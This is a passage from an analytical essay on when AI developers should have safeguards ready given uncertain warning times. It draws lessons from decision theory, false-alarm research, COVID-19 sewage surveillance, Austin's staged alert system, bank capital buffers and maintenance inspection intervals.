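| 4 | 20% | 9.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 19 | 5% | 7.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 99 | 1% | 6.0 months | 1.5 months |

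In the first row, being early is the worse mistake, so a wider spread is a reason to wait longer. This could happen if a safeguard blocked a lot of medical research to prevent a fairly mild harm. When being early and being late are equally bad, the spread doesn't change the deadline, because the best date is the median.

A developer and the public may also disagree about the ratio. If the developer keeps its promise to delay a model, being late mostly costs it sales. If it releases the model anyway, other people may bear most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses might use a ratio of 4 when the right figure for society is 99. With the wide spread, its safeguards would be ready about four months too late.

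### When the loss comes all at once

The newsvendor rule assumes that losses build up month by month, but a single attack could do all its damage at once. Let K be that one-time loss if the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready. In that case, the relevant probability is the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance per month that the danger arrives at time t if it hasn't arrived already.

Waiting another month saves c_e and adds an expected loss of about h(t) × K. If the hazard rate is rising, the safeguards should be ready when

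h(t) = c_e / K.

Suppose the loss equals the cost of having the safeguards in place for 100 months, so the critical hazard rate is 1 percent a month. With the same lognormal lead times, the deadline is 5.6 months after the warning if σ is 0.3 and one month after it if σ is 0.9.

The rule doesn't work if the hazard rate is constant or falling. With a constant rate above c_e/K, every month of waiting costs more than it saves, so the safeguards should be ready immediately. With a constant rate below c_e/K, they never become worth their cost. If the rate falls over time, the months just after the warning are the most dangerous, and the developer should again choose between having the safeguards at once and not building them. (A lognormal hazard rate does eventually fall, but in this example the danger will almost certainly have arrived before it falls back to 1 percent.)

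### The value of waiting

Both rules set the deadline when the warning comes, but a developer may learn more before the deadline arrives. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why a company may do well to delay an investment even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. If the company can't recover the money later, waiting gives it a chance to avoid a mistake. Waiting is more valuable when there is more uncertainty.

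Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of preventing $60 million of damage. Building it now looks worthwhile, because the expected benefit is $12 million. But if a three-month trial will show whether the danger is real, the developer can wait and build only if necessary, which reduces the expected cost from $10 million to $2 million.

The developer also has to consider q, the chance that a real danger arrives during the trial. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

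0.2 × [60q + 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 10q.

Waiting is therefore cheaper unless q is above 80 percent. If the damage were $600 million instead, the expected cost of waiting would be 2 + 118q, and building now would be cheaper once q is above 7 percent.

Two earlier papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, applied the idea of option value to irreversible damage. If people leave a wild valley alone, they can still develop it later, but once they develop it they may not be able to restore it. Uncertainty is then a reason to protect the valley while they learn more. The same argument favors early safeguards in AI, because a developer can switch off an unnecessary filter but can't retrieve stolen model weights or undo an epidemic.

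The money spent on a safeguard and the harm it prevents can both be irreversible, so the choice between building it now and waiting depends on their relative size and on how much the developer will learn before the danger arrives. Waiting has no option value if the evidence comes too late or is inconclusive, as with Anthropic's long biology trial. A developer can also spend a little now to design a safeguard and test a prototype, so that it can finish the work faster after a warning without yet paying for the whole system.

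### Planning for short timelines

Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than preparing too soon. Under the newsvendor rule, this means planning for a low percentile of the lead time.

However, the early cost they have in mind is for building infrastructure to test AI systems, which is useful no matter when the danger comes. The argument is weaker for expensive safeguards, and Sarma and colleagues say that aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. Badly designed rules could favor large companies over startups, hold back open-source development and prevent people from using AI for defense. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and slow to appear. Taken to extremes, the argument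 could also justify almost any safety spending, since there is always some small chance of a catastrophe.

The newsvendor rule partly answers this objection by giving each safeguard its own deadline. With the wide spread of lead times, a cheap safeguard with a cost ratio of 99 should be ready within 1.5 months of the warning. An expensive one with a ratio of 4 does not need to be ready until 5.6 months after the warning.

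Sarma and colleagues are also wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because AI has passed many striking milestones without a dramatic change in policy and nobody can fully foresee the right response. They would use indicators mainly to prompt a fresh assessment. But that gives a company the chance to explain a warning away. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing. They note that people under a tight deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. An if-then commitment makes this harder because the company has agreed to the response in advance.

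### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

So far, each false alarm has done a fixed amount of harm. It does more harm if it makes people less likely to act on the next alert. In the biology test example, lowering the alert threshold from 60 to 50 raises the hit rate from 84 to 98 percent. But if staff act on 95 percent of alerts at the higher threshold and only 80 percent at the lower one, the share of dangers they respond to falls slightly, from 80 to 78 percent.

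The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this "cry-wolf effect" in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then canceling the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. The article also describes Carnation, a town in Washington State where a dam siren gave eight false alarms in four years. At the first alarm, residents rushed to leave and blocked the roads. Later, nobody was joining the mayor at the evacuation site.

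Research on tornadoes gives mixed results. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent, holding other factors constant. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

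In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done within a month of a severe weather event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, even though their impressions of the false alarm rate didn't match the actual rate. Lim and colleagues found no such link in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

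Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, so experiments are a useful check. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave 2,000 people in the United Kingdom 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons. An extreme climate could wipe out a season's points unless the participant had bought protection. For the first nine seasons, some participants received accurate forecasts and others received forecasts that gave false alarms about half the time. When a warning came in the tenth season, participants who had received accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points for protection, and those who had received false alarms offered 305. A third group, whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons, offered 349.

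The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was small, at 0.2 standard deviations. It may also appear after a single false alarm. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for a later emergency vehicle, and two false alarms had no more effect than one.

None of these studies looked at AI developers, whose staff can examine the evidence behind an alert and have much longer to decide. They also have more to lose by responding, since a response can delay a product. Being open about errors may help, because UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce skepticism and build trust. Giving a probability with each warning may also help. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, the stated probability of an extreme season affected spending more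 than the forecasts' past errors did. A developer could report an alert as, for example, a 30 percent chance of a dangerous model within six months. If no such model appeared, staff would have less reason to dismiss the next alert.

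## What have epidemic alert systems learned about variable warning times?

Epidemiologists have measured many lead times, because COVID-19 came in waves and many cities tested their sewage for the virus. Their estimates vary widely, partly because the disease behaved differently from place to place and partly because researchers compared the sewage data with different measures. In Austin, Texas, researchers and officials built an alert system that resembles an if-then commitment. If hospital admissions rose above a set number, the city would tighten its restrictions.

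### How far ahead is sewage?

People with COVID-19 often shed the virus's genetic material in their stool, sometimes before they feel ill. Sewage tests may therefore show that an outbreak is growing before doctors see it.

During the first wave of COVID-19, Peccia, Zulli, Brackney and colleagues (2020) sampled sludge, the solids that settle out of sewage, at a plant in New Haven, Connecticut, that serves about 200,000 people. They collected 73 daily samples between 19 March and 1 June 2020 and estimated how many days the virus level in the sludge led other measures of the outbreak.

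| Measure of the outbreak | Lead of the sludge data |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by the day the patient gave the sample | 0–2 days |
| Hospital admissions | 1–4 days |
| Positive tests, by the day officials reported the result | 6–8 days |

The first and last rows differ by about six days, mainly because test results were slow to reach the public. Faster reporting would have removed most of the longest lead. The team's first draft was titled *SARS-CoV-2 RNA concentrations in primary municipal sewage sludge as a leading indicator*, which suggested a general early warning. In the published version, the team concluded that sludge did not lead test results dated by when patients gave their samples, though it could still give useful notice where reporting was slow.

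### Why published lead times disagree

Lead-time estimates from other places soon ranged from 0 to 14 days. In *Making Waves*, Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021), three employees of the wastewater-testing company Biobot Analytics, collected eight such studies and argued that sewage testing has no single lead time.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In upstate New York, the same samples ran six days ahead of new cases but three days ahead of "active cases", the total over the previous ten days. Some also comes from the method. The 14-day estimate, from Gandhinagar in India, came from looking at the curves, while most of the other studies calculated which shift in days gave the strongest correlation. Many shifts often fit almost equally well, and the one with the strongest correlation isn't always the most useful, because a health official might prefer a slightly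 less accurate forecast that comes several days earlier.

The lead from sewage tests also depends on how quickly other methods would find the cases. If a college tested every student every day, sewage tests would add almost no warning. If nobody looked for cases until people felt ill, sewage tests could provide at least the one to six days between shedding and symptoms.

For these reasons, Olesen and colleagues define lead time separately for each use. In a dormitory with no known cases, it is how much earlier sewage testing detects the first case than other methods would, and it is valuable if it leaves time to test or quarantine the residents. In a city where the virus is already common, they suspect that a few days' notice matters less than an independent check on whether infections are rising. Sewage testing can provide that check because it doesn't depend on who decides to get tested.

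Many studies also dated a sewage result to the day the sample was taken, even if the laboratory reported it days later. In *Making waves*, Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021) included the delays for both kinds of test in their calculations. Sewage can take up to 35 hours to reach a treatment plant, where staff often pool samples over 24 hours before sending them to a laboratory. A result typically arrives one to three days after shedding.

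Suppose a patient's symptoms begin on day 0. Shedding starts between day −2 and day 3, so the sewage result arrives between day −1 and day 6. If the patient takes a test as soon as symptoms begin, that result arrives between day 0 and day 3. The sewage result can therefore arrive anywhere from four days before the patient's test result (3 − (−1)) to six days after it (6 − 0). Sewage testing does better where patient tests are scarce or many infected people never feel ill.

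AI developers could make similar mistakes. A developer leaves out the detection delay if it dates a warning to the day it finished training a model instead of the day it understood the test results. A quick biology quiz might also give a warning six months before a laboratory trial does because the trial is slow, but that six-month lead wouldn't measure how far away the danger is. To be useful for planning, a lead time has to end at the event that a particular safeguard must precede, such as the training of a model that thieves would want to steal.

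### Variation between places and waves

Differences in laboratory methods can't explain all of the variation. *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater* (Schenk, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) used one laboratory's measurements from 189 treatment plants in 40 states. In the first of two national waves between May 2023 and June 2024, the median date of the states' sewage peaks was nine days before the median date of their hospital admission peaks. In the second wave, the gap was four days.

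Warning times varied even more between states. For ten states, the researchers averaged the gap between the peak in sewage virus levels and the peak in hospital admissions over both waves. Sewage levels peaked 12 days before admissions in California and Massachusetts, but 7.5 days after them in Idaho. The mean lead across the ten states was 5.7 days, with a standard deviation of 6.7 days. Hospitals that needed three days' notice of the peak would have had it in only seven of the ten states.

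Idaho's sewage data ran late when the researchers compared peaks, but three days ahead when they aligned the whole curves. Peaks are also of limited use for alerts, since nobody can be sure that numbers have peaked until they start to fall.

In *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) compared 345 sewage samples, taken over five and a half years in Montpellier, France, with 15 measures of public health. During the pandemic, the virus level in sewage led hospital admissions by 8 to 12 days. Across all measures and waves, statistically significant leads ranged from 2.5 to 30 days. In the first Omicron wave, however, emergency treatment for suspected COVID-19 rose before the sewage signal did. The researchers note that finding a lead in old data is not the same as forecasting.

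*Targeting a free viral fraction enhances the early alert potential*, a comparison of sewage-testing methods, attributes the shorter warnings with Omicron partly to people becoming ill sooner after infection. It cautions against applying lead times from one variant to another. AI developers have the same problem if they measure a lead time on one generation of models and then change how they train the next.

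### How Austin chose its alert thresholds

In spring 2020, Austin's leaders wanted to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed while making restrictions as short as possible. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for a city that could switch only between relaxed restrictions and a lockdown. The warning indicator was daily COVID-19 hospital admissions, averaged over a week, because case counts changed with the supply of tests and deaths came too late to be useful.

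The best rule was to lock down at 80 hospital admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and at 215 a day after that. Of the rules that kept the chance of running out of hospital beds at or below 1 percent, it required the fewest days of lockdown, 135 on average. An arbitrary threshold of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

The system that Austin adopted had more stages. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, explain how they chose thresholds for a version with four: blue, yellow, orange and red. They focused on intensive care, because those beds would run out before ordinary ones. The method had five steps:

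1. Fit a model of the epidemic to Austin's hospital data.
2. Estimate how much each stage reduces transmission, and give each day in a stage a cost. Each stage costs ten times as much per day as the one below it.
3. Simulate the next year 300 times for each set of thresholds, changing the stage whenever average admissions cross a threshold.
4. Reject any thresholds that let demand exceed the city's 331 intensive-care beds in more than 5 percent of the runs, and choose the cheapest of the rest.
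5. Check the chosen thresholds on 300 new runs.

The best thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. In the new runs, demand exceeded the number of beds 2.7 percent of the time.

The simulated epidemic includes the delay from infection to hospital admission. After catching the virus, people go through an incubation period and become infectious. Some then develop symptoms, and some of those go into hospital and later into intensive care. Each step takes time, and the number of people who take it on a given day varies by chance. Restrictions prevent new infections, but people who already have the virus keep arriving at hospitals after the rules change, so the threshold has to leave enough beds for them.

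Suppose admissions are doubling every ten days and patients enter hospital exactly ten days after infection. Even if a lockdown stopped all new infections immediately, daily admissions would double before they fell. If they had been doubling every five days, they would quadruple. A city that could handle no more than 240 admissions a day would have to lock down at 120 a day in the first case and at 60 in the second.

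Yang and colleagues also simulated other policies, including one based on France's national thresholds and one based on advice from the Harvard Global Health Institute.

| Policy | Threshold for the strictest stage | Chance of too few intensive-care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best four-stage system | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Best two-stage system | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
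| Four stages, designed around all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 |
| French thresholds | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive-care beds | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard thresholds | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

The French rule left a large safety buffer, triggering the strictest stage while 132 of the 331 beds were still free of COVID-19 patients. But patients reach intensive care late in their illness, and by then many other people have caught the virus. The rule therefore led to more days in the strictest stage than the best four-stage system did, and hospitals still ran out of beds far more often. The Harvard rule was too cautious, protecting the hospitals but leading to three times as many days under the strictest restrictions.

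Intermediate stages also helped, because without them the median time in the strictest stage rose from 14 days to 65. A developer could likewise respond to a first alert by testing more often, and save burdensome restrictions for a later one.

### How the system worked in practice

Austin began using its alert system in May 2020. According to UT Austin's *System Linked to Operational Hospitals, Shorter Lockdowns, Lives Saved*, the area's three hospital groups supplied daily admissions data and capacity estimates that most US cities lacked at the time. The university said the system's thresholds gave a "95% guarantee" that hospitals would cope.

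That figure depended on the number of beds. In October 2020, the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated and found that the orange and red stages should start sooner. City leaders worried that a sudden change would damage public trust, so they did not announce it until admissions began to rise.

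Austin entered the red stage on 23 December 2020. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked 20 days later at just below 200. If the city had kept thresholds designed for 331 beds, it would have acted later and might well have run out of beds.

By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 across Texas. The Austin area also spent fewer days under state-ordered winter restrictions than any of the state's other 21 hospital regions. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the system, and Austin may differ from the rest of Texas in other ways. One winter is also too little data to tell whether the risk of running out of beds was 5 percent, especially since the restrictions were meant to prevent the surge that the alert predicted.

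The researchers checked their assumptions every week. Until spring 2021, the cut in capacity was the only change that called for new thresholds. Then the Delta variant arrived. It spread more easily, made people ill sooner, put more of them in hospital and kept them in intensive care longer.

In October 2021, Arslan, Morton and colleagues tested the thresholds against the Delta variant in *Projections for Variants of Concern under Austin's COVID-19 Staged-Alert System*. By then the system had five stages, and red began at 50 admissions a day. The weakness was the rule for relaxing to the lowest stage, which the city could do once admissions fell below five a day. The city did so in about 4 percent of the simulations, and each time a surge followed that could threaten intensive-care capacity.

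Four weeks later, *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (2021) reported results from an updated model. The share of simulations with such a surge had risen to 21 percent under the same thresholds. It proposed that the city relax to the lowest stage only if there were also fewer than five reported cases per 100,000 people in the past week. With that extra condition, none of the 300 simulations had a surge that winter. Case counts were useful as a second check before lifting restrictions, even though they had been too unreliable to trigger them.

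### Applying the method to AI

A developer could choose its alert threshold in the same way. Each simulation would draw a rate of AI progress, a distance between the alert threshold and the danger, a wait for the next test, and the time needed to interpret the results and to build and check the safeguards. The developer would find the highest alert threshold at which the safeguards were late in at most, say, 5 percent of the simulations. This method can handle progress that speeds up partway through, or a slow response that coincides with fast progress, which a simple formula cannot.

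The developer would need to repeat the exercise whenever an important assumption changed. A new training method could shorten the lead time, as Delta's shorter incubation period did for hospitals. Losing security staff could slow the response. A biology test could also become so easy for new models that it no longer distinguished between them.

However, the inputs would be much weaker than Austin's. Epidemiologists can compare many waves in many cities, while a developer may cross a capability threshold only once. Epidemiologists also understand how infections spread from person to person, and they can measure how long each stage of the illness lasts. Nobody has a comparable model of how dangerous AI capabilities develop. Hospital admissions are also part of the harm that Austin wanted to limit, whereas a test score is only indirect evidence of danger.

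Austin could impose restrictions within days and lift them when a wave passed, whereas AI safeguards can take months to build, and the capability that makes them necessary does not recede. A developer therefore needs much more warning time than Austin did, but has far less data for estimating it.

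## What have bank regulators learned about variable warning times?

Bank regulators' problem resembles an AI developer's more than Austin's did. A typical country has a banking crisis only once every 20 to 25 years, and the main protection takes a year or more to build. Regulators have tied that protection to a warning indicator since 2010. But the warnings' timing has been unreliable, and many countries now keep part of the protection in place all the time.

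### Which signals count as correct?

Economists often judge warnings of financial crises by the signals approach, which Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart used in an influential 1999 study. An indicator gives a signal when it passes a threshold. The signal is correct if a crisis begins within 24 months, and a false alarm otherwise. To compare indicators, economists divide the share of calm months with a signal by the share of pre-crisis months with one. This noise-to-signal ratio is 1 for a useless indicator and lower for a better one.

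In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) tested 24 indicators against 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises. The best monthly indicator of banking crises was the real exchange rate, which adjusts the value of a currency for inflation. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.35. A signal raised the chance of a crisis from about 10 percent to 24 percent, so about three signals in four were false, and the indicator missed almost half of the crises. The difference between domestic and foreign interest rates gave a signal before every crisis, but it gave so many false signals that each one raised the chance of a crisis only from 12 to 16 percent.

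Official measures of safety can be poor warnings. Reinhart and colleagues also cite work by Liliana Rojas-Suarez on banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, a standard measure of its strength, gave warning of only 7 percent of crises, compared with 73 percent for the gap between the interest rates that banks charged and paid.

The 24-month window is less useful for planning because it counts a signal one month before a crisis as much as one a year before. The same economists noted this in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* (2000), so they calculated how many months before a crisis each indicator gave its first signal, on average. But an average doesn't show how often the signal came too late.

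The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, has used a three-year window with two thresholds. According to its paper *What do EWIs tell us?*, the BIS set the amber threshold to catch at least 90 percent of past crises and the stricter red threshold to catch at least two-thirds. These thresholds are like the stages of Austin's system, but a regulator who sees red still doesn't know whether the crisis is three months or three years away.

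### How early is early enough?

*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) starts from what regulators need. An indicator should be stable and should signal a crisis early enough for them to act, but not so early that the signal is useless.

An earlier draft, *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (2012), explains the time limits. Economic data arrive late, officials usually watch a trend for a while before they act, and banks can have a year to raise more capital. If these steps take three, six and twelve months, regulators need 21 months of warning. Drehmann and Juselius suggest a minimum of one and a half to two years, though their tests also count signals that come later than that.

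They set the upper limit at five years because, if regulators act too early, political pressure may weaken their measures before the crisis comes. Restrictions are unpopular during a boom, when people are making money and many can buy their first home, and someone will always argue that this time is different. Stability matters because an indicator that keeps crossing its threshold in both directions gives regulators contradictory signals.

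The draft tests four indicators on quarterly data covering 27 countries and 25 crises, starting in 1980 where possible. The credit-to-GDP gap measures how far private debt, as a share of the economy, is above its long-term trend. The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and required repayments. The table gives each indicator's area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect).

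| Indicator | Crisis at any time in the next five years | Performance at specific times before a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.93 | About 0.80 throughout, with a high of 0.84 in the second year before |
| Debt service ratio | 0.91 | Improves steadily, to almost 0.90 in the last quarter before |
| Property price gap | 0.80 | Best two to three years before, then fades |
| GDP growth | 0.75 | No clear value, except that a fall is a warning shortly before |

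GDP growth looks like a fairly good indicator over the five-year window, but its value almost disappears when the researchers look at one quarter at a time. Property prices usually peaked about two years before a crisis and had fallen almost back to trend when it began, so regulators who relaxed when the indicator fell would have done so as the crisis approached.

The debt service ratio is most accurate in the last year before a crisis, when banks no longer have time to raise capital. A regulator that needs a year or two to act is therefore better off with the credit-to-GDP gap. Similarly, an AI developer that needs nine months to finish its safeguards should judge a test by how well it predicts dangers at least nine months away. A test that works best a month before the danger could still trigger an interim measure.

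### A buffer with a formula

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, through shares and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. In 2010, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities can require banks to hold this extra capital when credit is growing too fast, and lift the requirement in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

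The Committee's guidance includes a formula for the size of the buffer, as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. If G is the credit-to-GDP gap in percentage points, then

- the buffer is 0 if G is 2 or less;
- it is 2.5 × (G − 2) / 8 percent if G is between 2 and 10;
- it is 2.5 percent if G is 10 or more.

For example, if private debt is 156 percent of GDP and its trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

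This is an if-then rule whose response grows as the indicator rises. Authorities announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before banks have to comply, but they can release it immediately.

The formula is only a starting point. European Union law calls for "guided discretion", which Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö (2015) describe as basing a decision on chosen indicators but leaving room for judgment, because the indicators are uncertain. This lets an authority ignore a misleading signal, but it could also use that freedom to delay an unpopular decision.

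Acting too late can be worse than not acting. Coudert and Idier (2017) warn that raising the buffer just before a crisis would put more pressure on banks that are about to be in trouble, so they want forecasts at least one to three years ahead. The newsvendor rule doesn't account for this harm, because it assumes a late safeguard still helps once it is ready.

### A gap that changes afterward

To calculate the credit-to-GDP gap, a regulator has to estimate the long-term trend without knowing what comes next. If debt rises quickly for three years, the rise could be a temporary boom or the start of a higher trend, and only later data can show which.

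Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the change came from new estimates of the trend, not from corrections to the underlying data. Suppose debt is 158 percent of GDP and the trend appears to be 150 percent. The gap appears to be 8 points, and the formula gives a buffer of about 1.9 percent. If later data show that the trend was 155 percent, the gap was 3 points and the buffer should have been 0.3 percent.

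The gap can still be a good warning despite these revisions. Drehmann and Juselius calculated each quarter's trend using only data up to that quarter, and the gap still did well. A regulator needs an indicator that predicts crises, even if later data change its estimate of the trend. In a study of the United Kingdom, Giese found that the gap had given advance warning of past crises and that revisions did not seem to be an important problem there. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but still calls the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

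The gap may be less reliable when the financial system is changing. In an emerging economy that has just opened up its banking system, debt can rise far above its old trend because more people and companies can borrow safely. AI developers could have a similar problem if a new training method raised test scores without bringing a model much closer to danger.

### The shock of March 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed a bigger weakness in the rule. The shock did not come from excessive borrowing, so even a perfect measure of credit could not have predicted it. Few countries had built up a buffer by March 2020, and the United States had left its buffer at zero.

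The United Kingdom was better prepared, but its full buffer was not yet in place when the pandemic came. The Bank of England had decided in 2019 to raise the buffer from 1 to 2 percent and had given banks until December 2020 to comply. In response to the pandemic, it canceled the increase and cut the buffer to zero. In July 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, it had also released a smaller buffer before banks had to comply with it.

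Sweden had more to release, and it cut its buffer from 2.5 percent to zero in March 2020 to encourage lending. Its regulator judged that the cut had helped. But governments were also giving households and businesses a lot of support at the time, so it is hard to know how much the cut contributed.

### A buffer for normal times

Many countries have since adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks must hold even when risks are neither high nor low. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted one or were doing so, with targets from 0.5 to 2 percent. The latest target dates were in October 2026, for Spain and Greece.

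Authorities gave several reasons for the change. They wanted more capital that they could release in a crisis, even one unrelated to credit. They also knew they might recognize a growing risk too late or underestimate it. Banks can be reluctant to use their other buffers during a crisis, but they may be more willing to lend if the authority explicitly lowers the requirement.

In some countries, the neutral buffer only makes banks start building capital earlier, and the total at the height of a boom is the same as before. In others, it is added on top of the previous maximum, so the total is higher.

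The model in Drehmann and Juselius' draft helps explain why a regulator might choose a standing buffer. If the warning indicator is useless, the regulator can only require the buffer all the time or never. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year, the buffer costs r a year, and it prevents a loss of b if a crisis comes. A standing buffer is worthwhile if 0.05b is greater than r, which means b must be more than 20 times r.

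Now suppose the regulator has an indicator that gives a signal before 75 percent of crises and in 20 percent of the years with no crisis ahead. If it requires the buffer only after a signal, banks hold it in about 23 percent of years. This saves an average of 0.77r a year compared with a permanent buffer. But a quarter of crises come without a signal, so the regulator loses an average of 0.05 × 0.25 × b, or 0.0125b, a year. The permanent buffer is better only if b is more than about 62 times r.

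If half of the correct signals come too late for banks to comply, the buffer will be missing in 62.5 percent of crises instead of 25 percent. The expected loss rises to 0.031b, and the permanent buffer is better once b is more than about 25 times r. Late signals greatly strengthen the case for a permanent buffer, even though the indicator detects as many crises as before.

To set a standing buffer, regulators need to know how large losses could be, but not when they will come. The Dutch central bank based its 2 percent buffer partly on the losses of Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, which reached €12 billion at their worst. The European Central Bank is developing a method that uses data from 318 banks to find losses that its model can't explain, which existing requirements are therefore less likely to cover. A 1 percent buffer would cover these losses in three quarters of cases, and a 1.5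 percent buffer would cover them in nine tenths.

### Results, costs and objections

There is little evidence yet on how well the neutral buffer works, because most countries started building it only after the pandemic. The Czech Republic, which had one earlier, cut its total buffer in two steps to 0.5 percent by June 2020, half of the neutral rate, and kept that remaining half in case losses grew. Hong Kong reduced its buffer from 1 to 0.5 percent in October 2024 to help banks support a weak economy. These cases show that authorities are willing to release a neutral buffer, but not how many loans or jobs the release saves.

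A country that has released its buffer is also less protected until it builds a new one, because banks would have less capital to release if a second shock came. The Bank of England began to restore its buffer in December 2021, and the full 2 percent did not take effect until July 2023, more than three years after the release. Poland's policy is normally to wait at least two years after a release before fully restoring the neutral buffer.

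The main drawback is that higher capital requirements can reduce lending and economic activity. Authorities try to limit this effect by building the buffer slowly while banks are profitable, so that banks can add to their capital from profits instead of lending less. The Netherlands and Sweden each took two years to reach 2 percent. The effect is smaller still if the new buffer replaces another requirement. The United Kingdom lowered other requirements when it raised its neutral rate from 1 to 2 percent, but most countries did not.

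A neutral buffer can also duplicate existing protection. Estonia and the Netherlands avoided this by using it to replace other buffers. Some countries' laws rule out a neutral buffer because they allow a buffer only when credit growth is excessive. Hong Kong had to remove that condition from its rules in 2023. The Basel Committee (2024) supports letting authorities choose a neutral buffer but does not require one, and it takes no position on whether other tools would be better.

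### How far the lesson applies to AI

The banks' experience suggests that AI developers should rely more on standing safeguards when the timing of warnings is unreliable, especially if a safeguard's burden is small compared with the harm it could prevent. However, bank capital has advantages that AI safeguards lack.

Capital absorbs losses from any source, so the buffers that Swedish and British banks had built against risky lending were also useful in a pandemic. AI safeguards are much more specific. A filter that blocks advice on biological weapons doesn't stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, so a developer still has to predict which dangers to prepare for.

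Banks can also build up capital in good times and use it in bad ones, and regulators can lift the requirement when it becomes most burdensome. An AI developer can't save up filtering for later, and it has to keep the filter running when the danger arrives, which is when a bank regulator would relax its rule. The filter may also become less effective as models change and people find new ways around it. A developer can prepare some things in advance, such as tested software and trained staff, but it has to keep them up to date.

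Banks and AI developers also face different competitive pressures. When a country raises its buffer, foreign banks generally have to apply the same rate, up to 2.5 percent, to their loans there, so they don't gain an advantage over local banks. A developer that voluntarily adopts a costly standing safeguard has no such protection from its competitors.

Bank regulators can use past losses to decide how large a standing buffer should be, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. With a standing safeguard, developers no longer have to predict when a danger will arrive, though they still have to judge how strong the safeguard needs to be.

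## What have maintenance engineers and earthquake scientists learned?

A developer that relies on warnings has to decide how often to test for them. Maintenance engineers face the same question with machines, and they can calculate how many failures a given inspection schedule will miss. Earthquake scientists' instruments run all the time, so they instead have to decide how strong a sign should be to trigger an alert.

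### From a detectable fault to a failure

Airlines once replaced or overhauled many parts at fixed ages. United Airlines studied how its components failed and found that 89 percent had no age at which they began to wear out, so an age limit could not make them more reliable. Reliability-centered maintenance, which grew out of this kind of work, relies where possible on regular inspections for early evidence of a fault, and engineers repair only the parts that show it.

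The P-F interval is the time between potential failure (P), when an inspection could first detect the fault, and functional failure (F), when the part stops doing its job. In an example from Assetivity's *Introduction to the PF interval*, P is when a bearing first reaches 65 degrees Celsius and F is when it seizes. For an AI developer, P corresponds to the alert threshold and the P-F interval corresponds to the lead time.

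Warning time depends on the inspection as well as the fault. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* describes a car exhaust that falls off because its bracket has rusted through. The driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic who looked under the car could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. An AI developer may likewise gain warning time by finding a better test.

The usual rule is to leave no more than half the P-F interval between inspections. If a fault always takes six months to cause a failure, inspections every three months will find it with at least three months left to repair it. They also give engineers a second chance if the first inspection misses it.

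Engineers should apply this rule to the shortest plausible P-F interval, because some faults develop faster than average. If faults take six months on average but some take only two, inspections every three months will miss a third of the two-month faults. Applying the half rule to the two-month interval would mean inspecting monthly.

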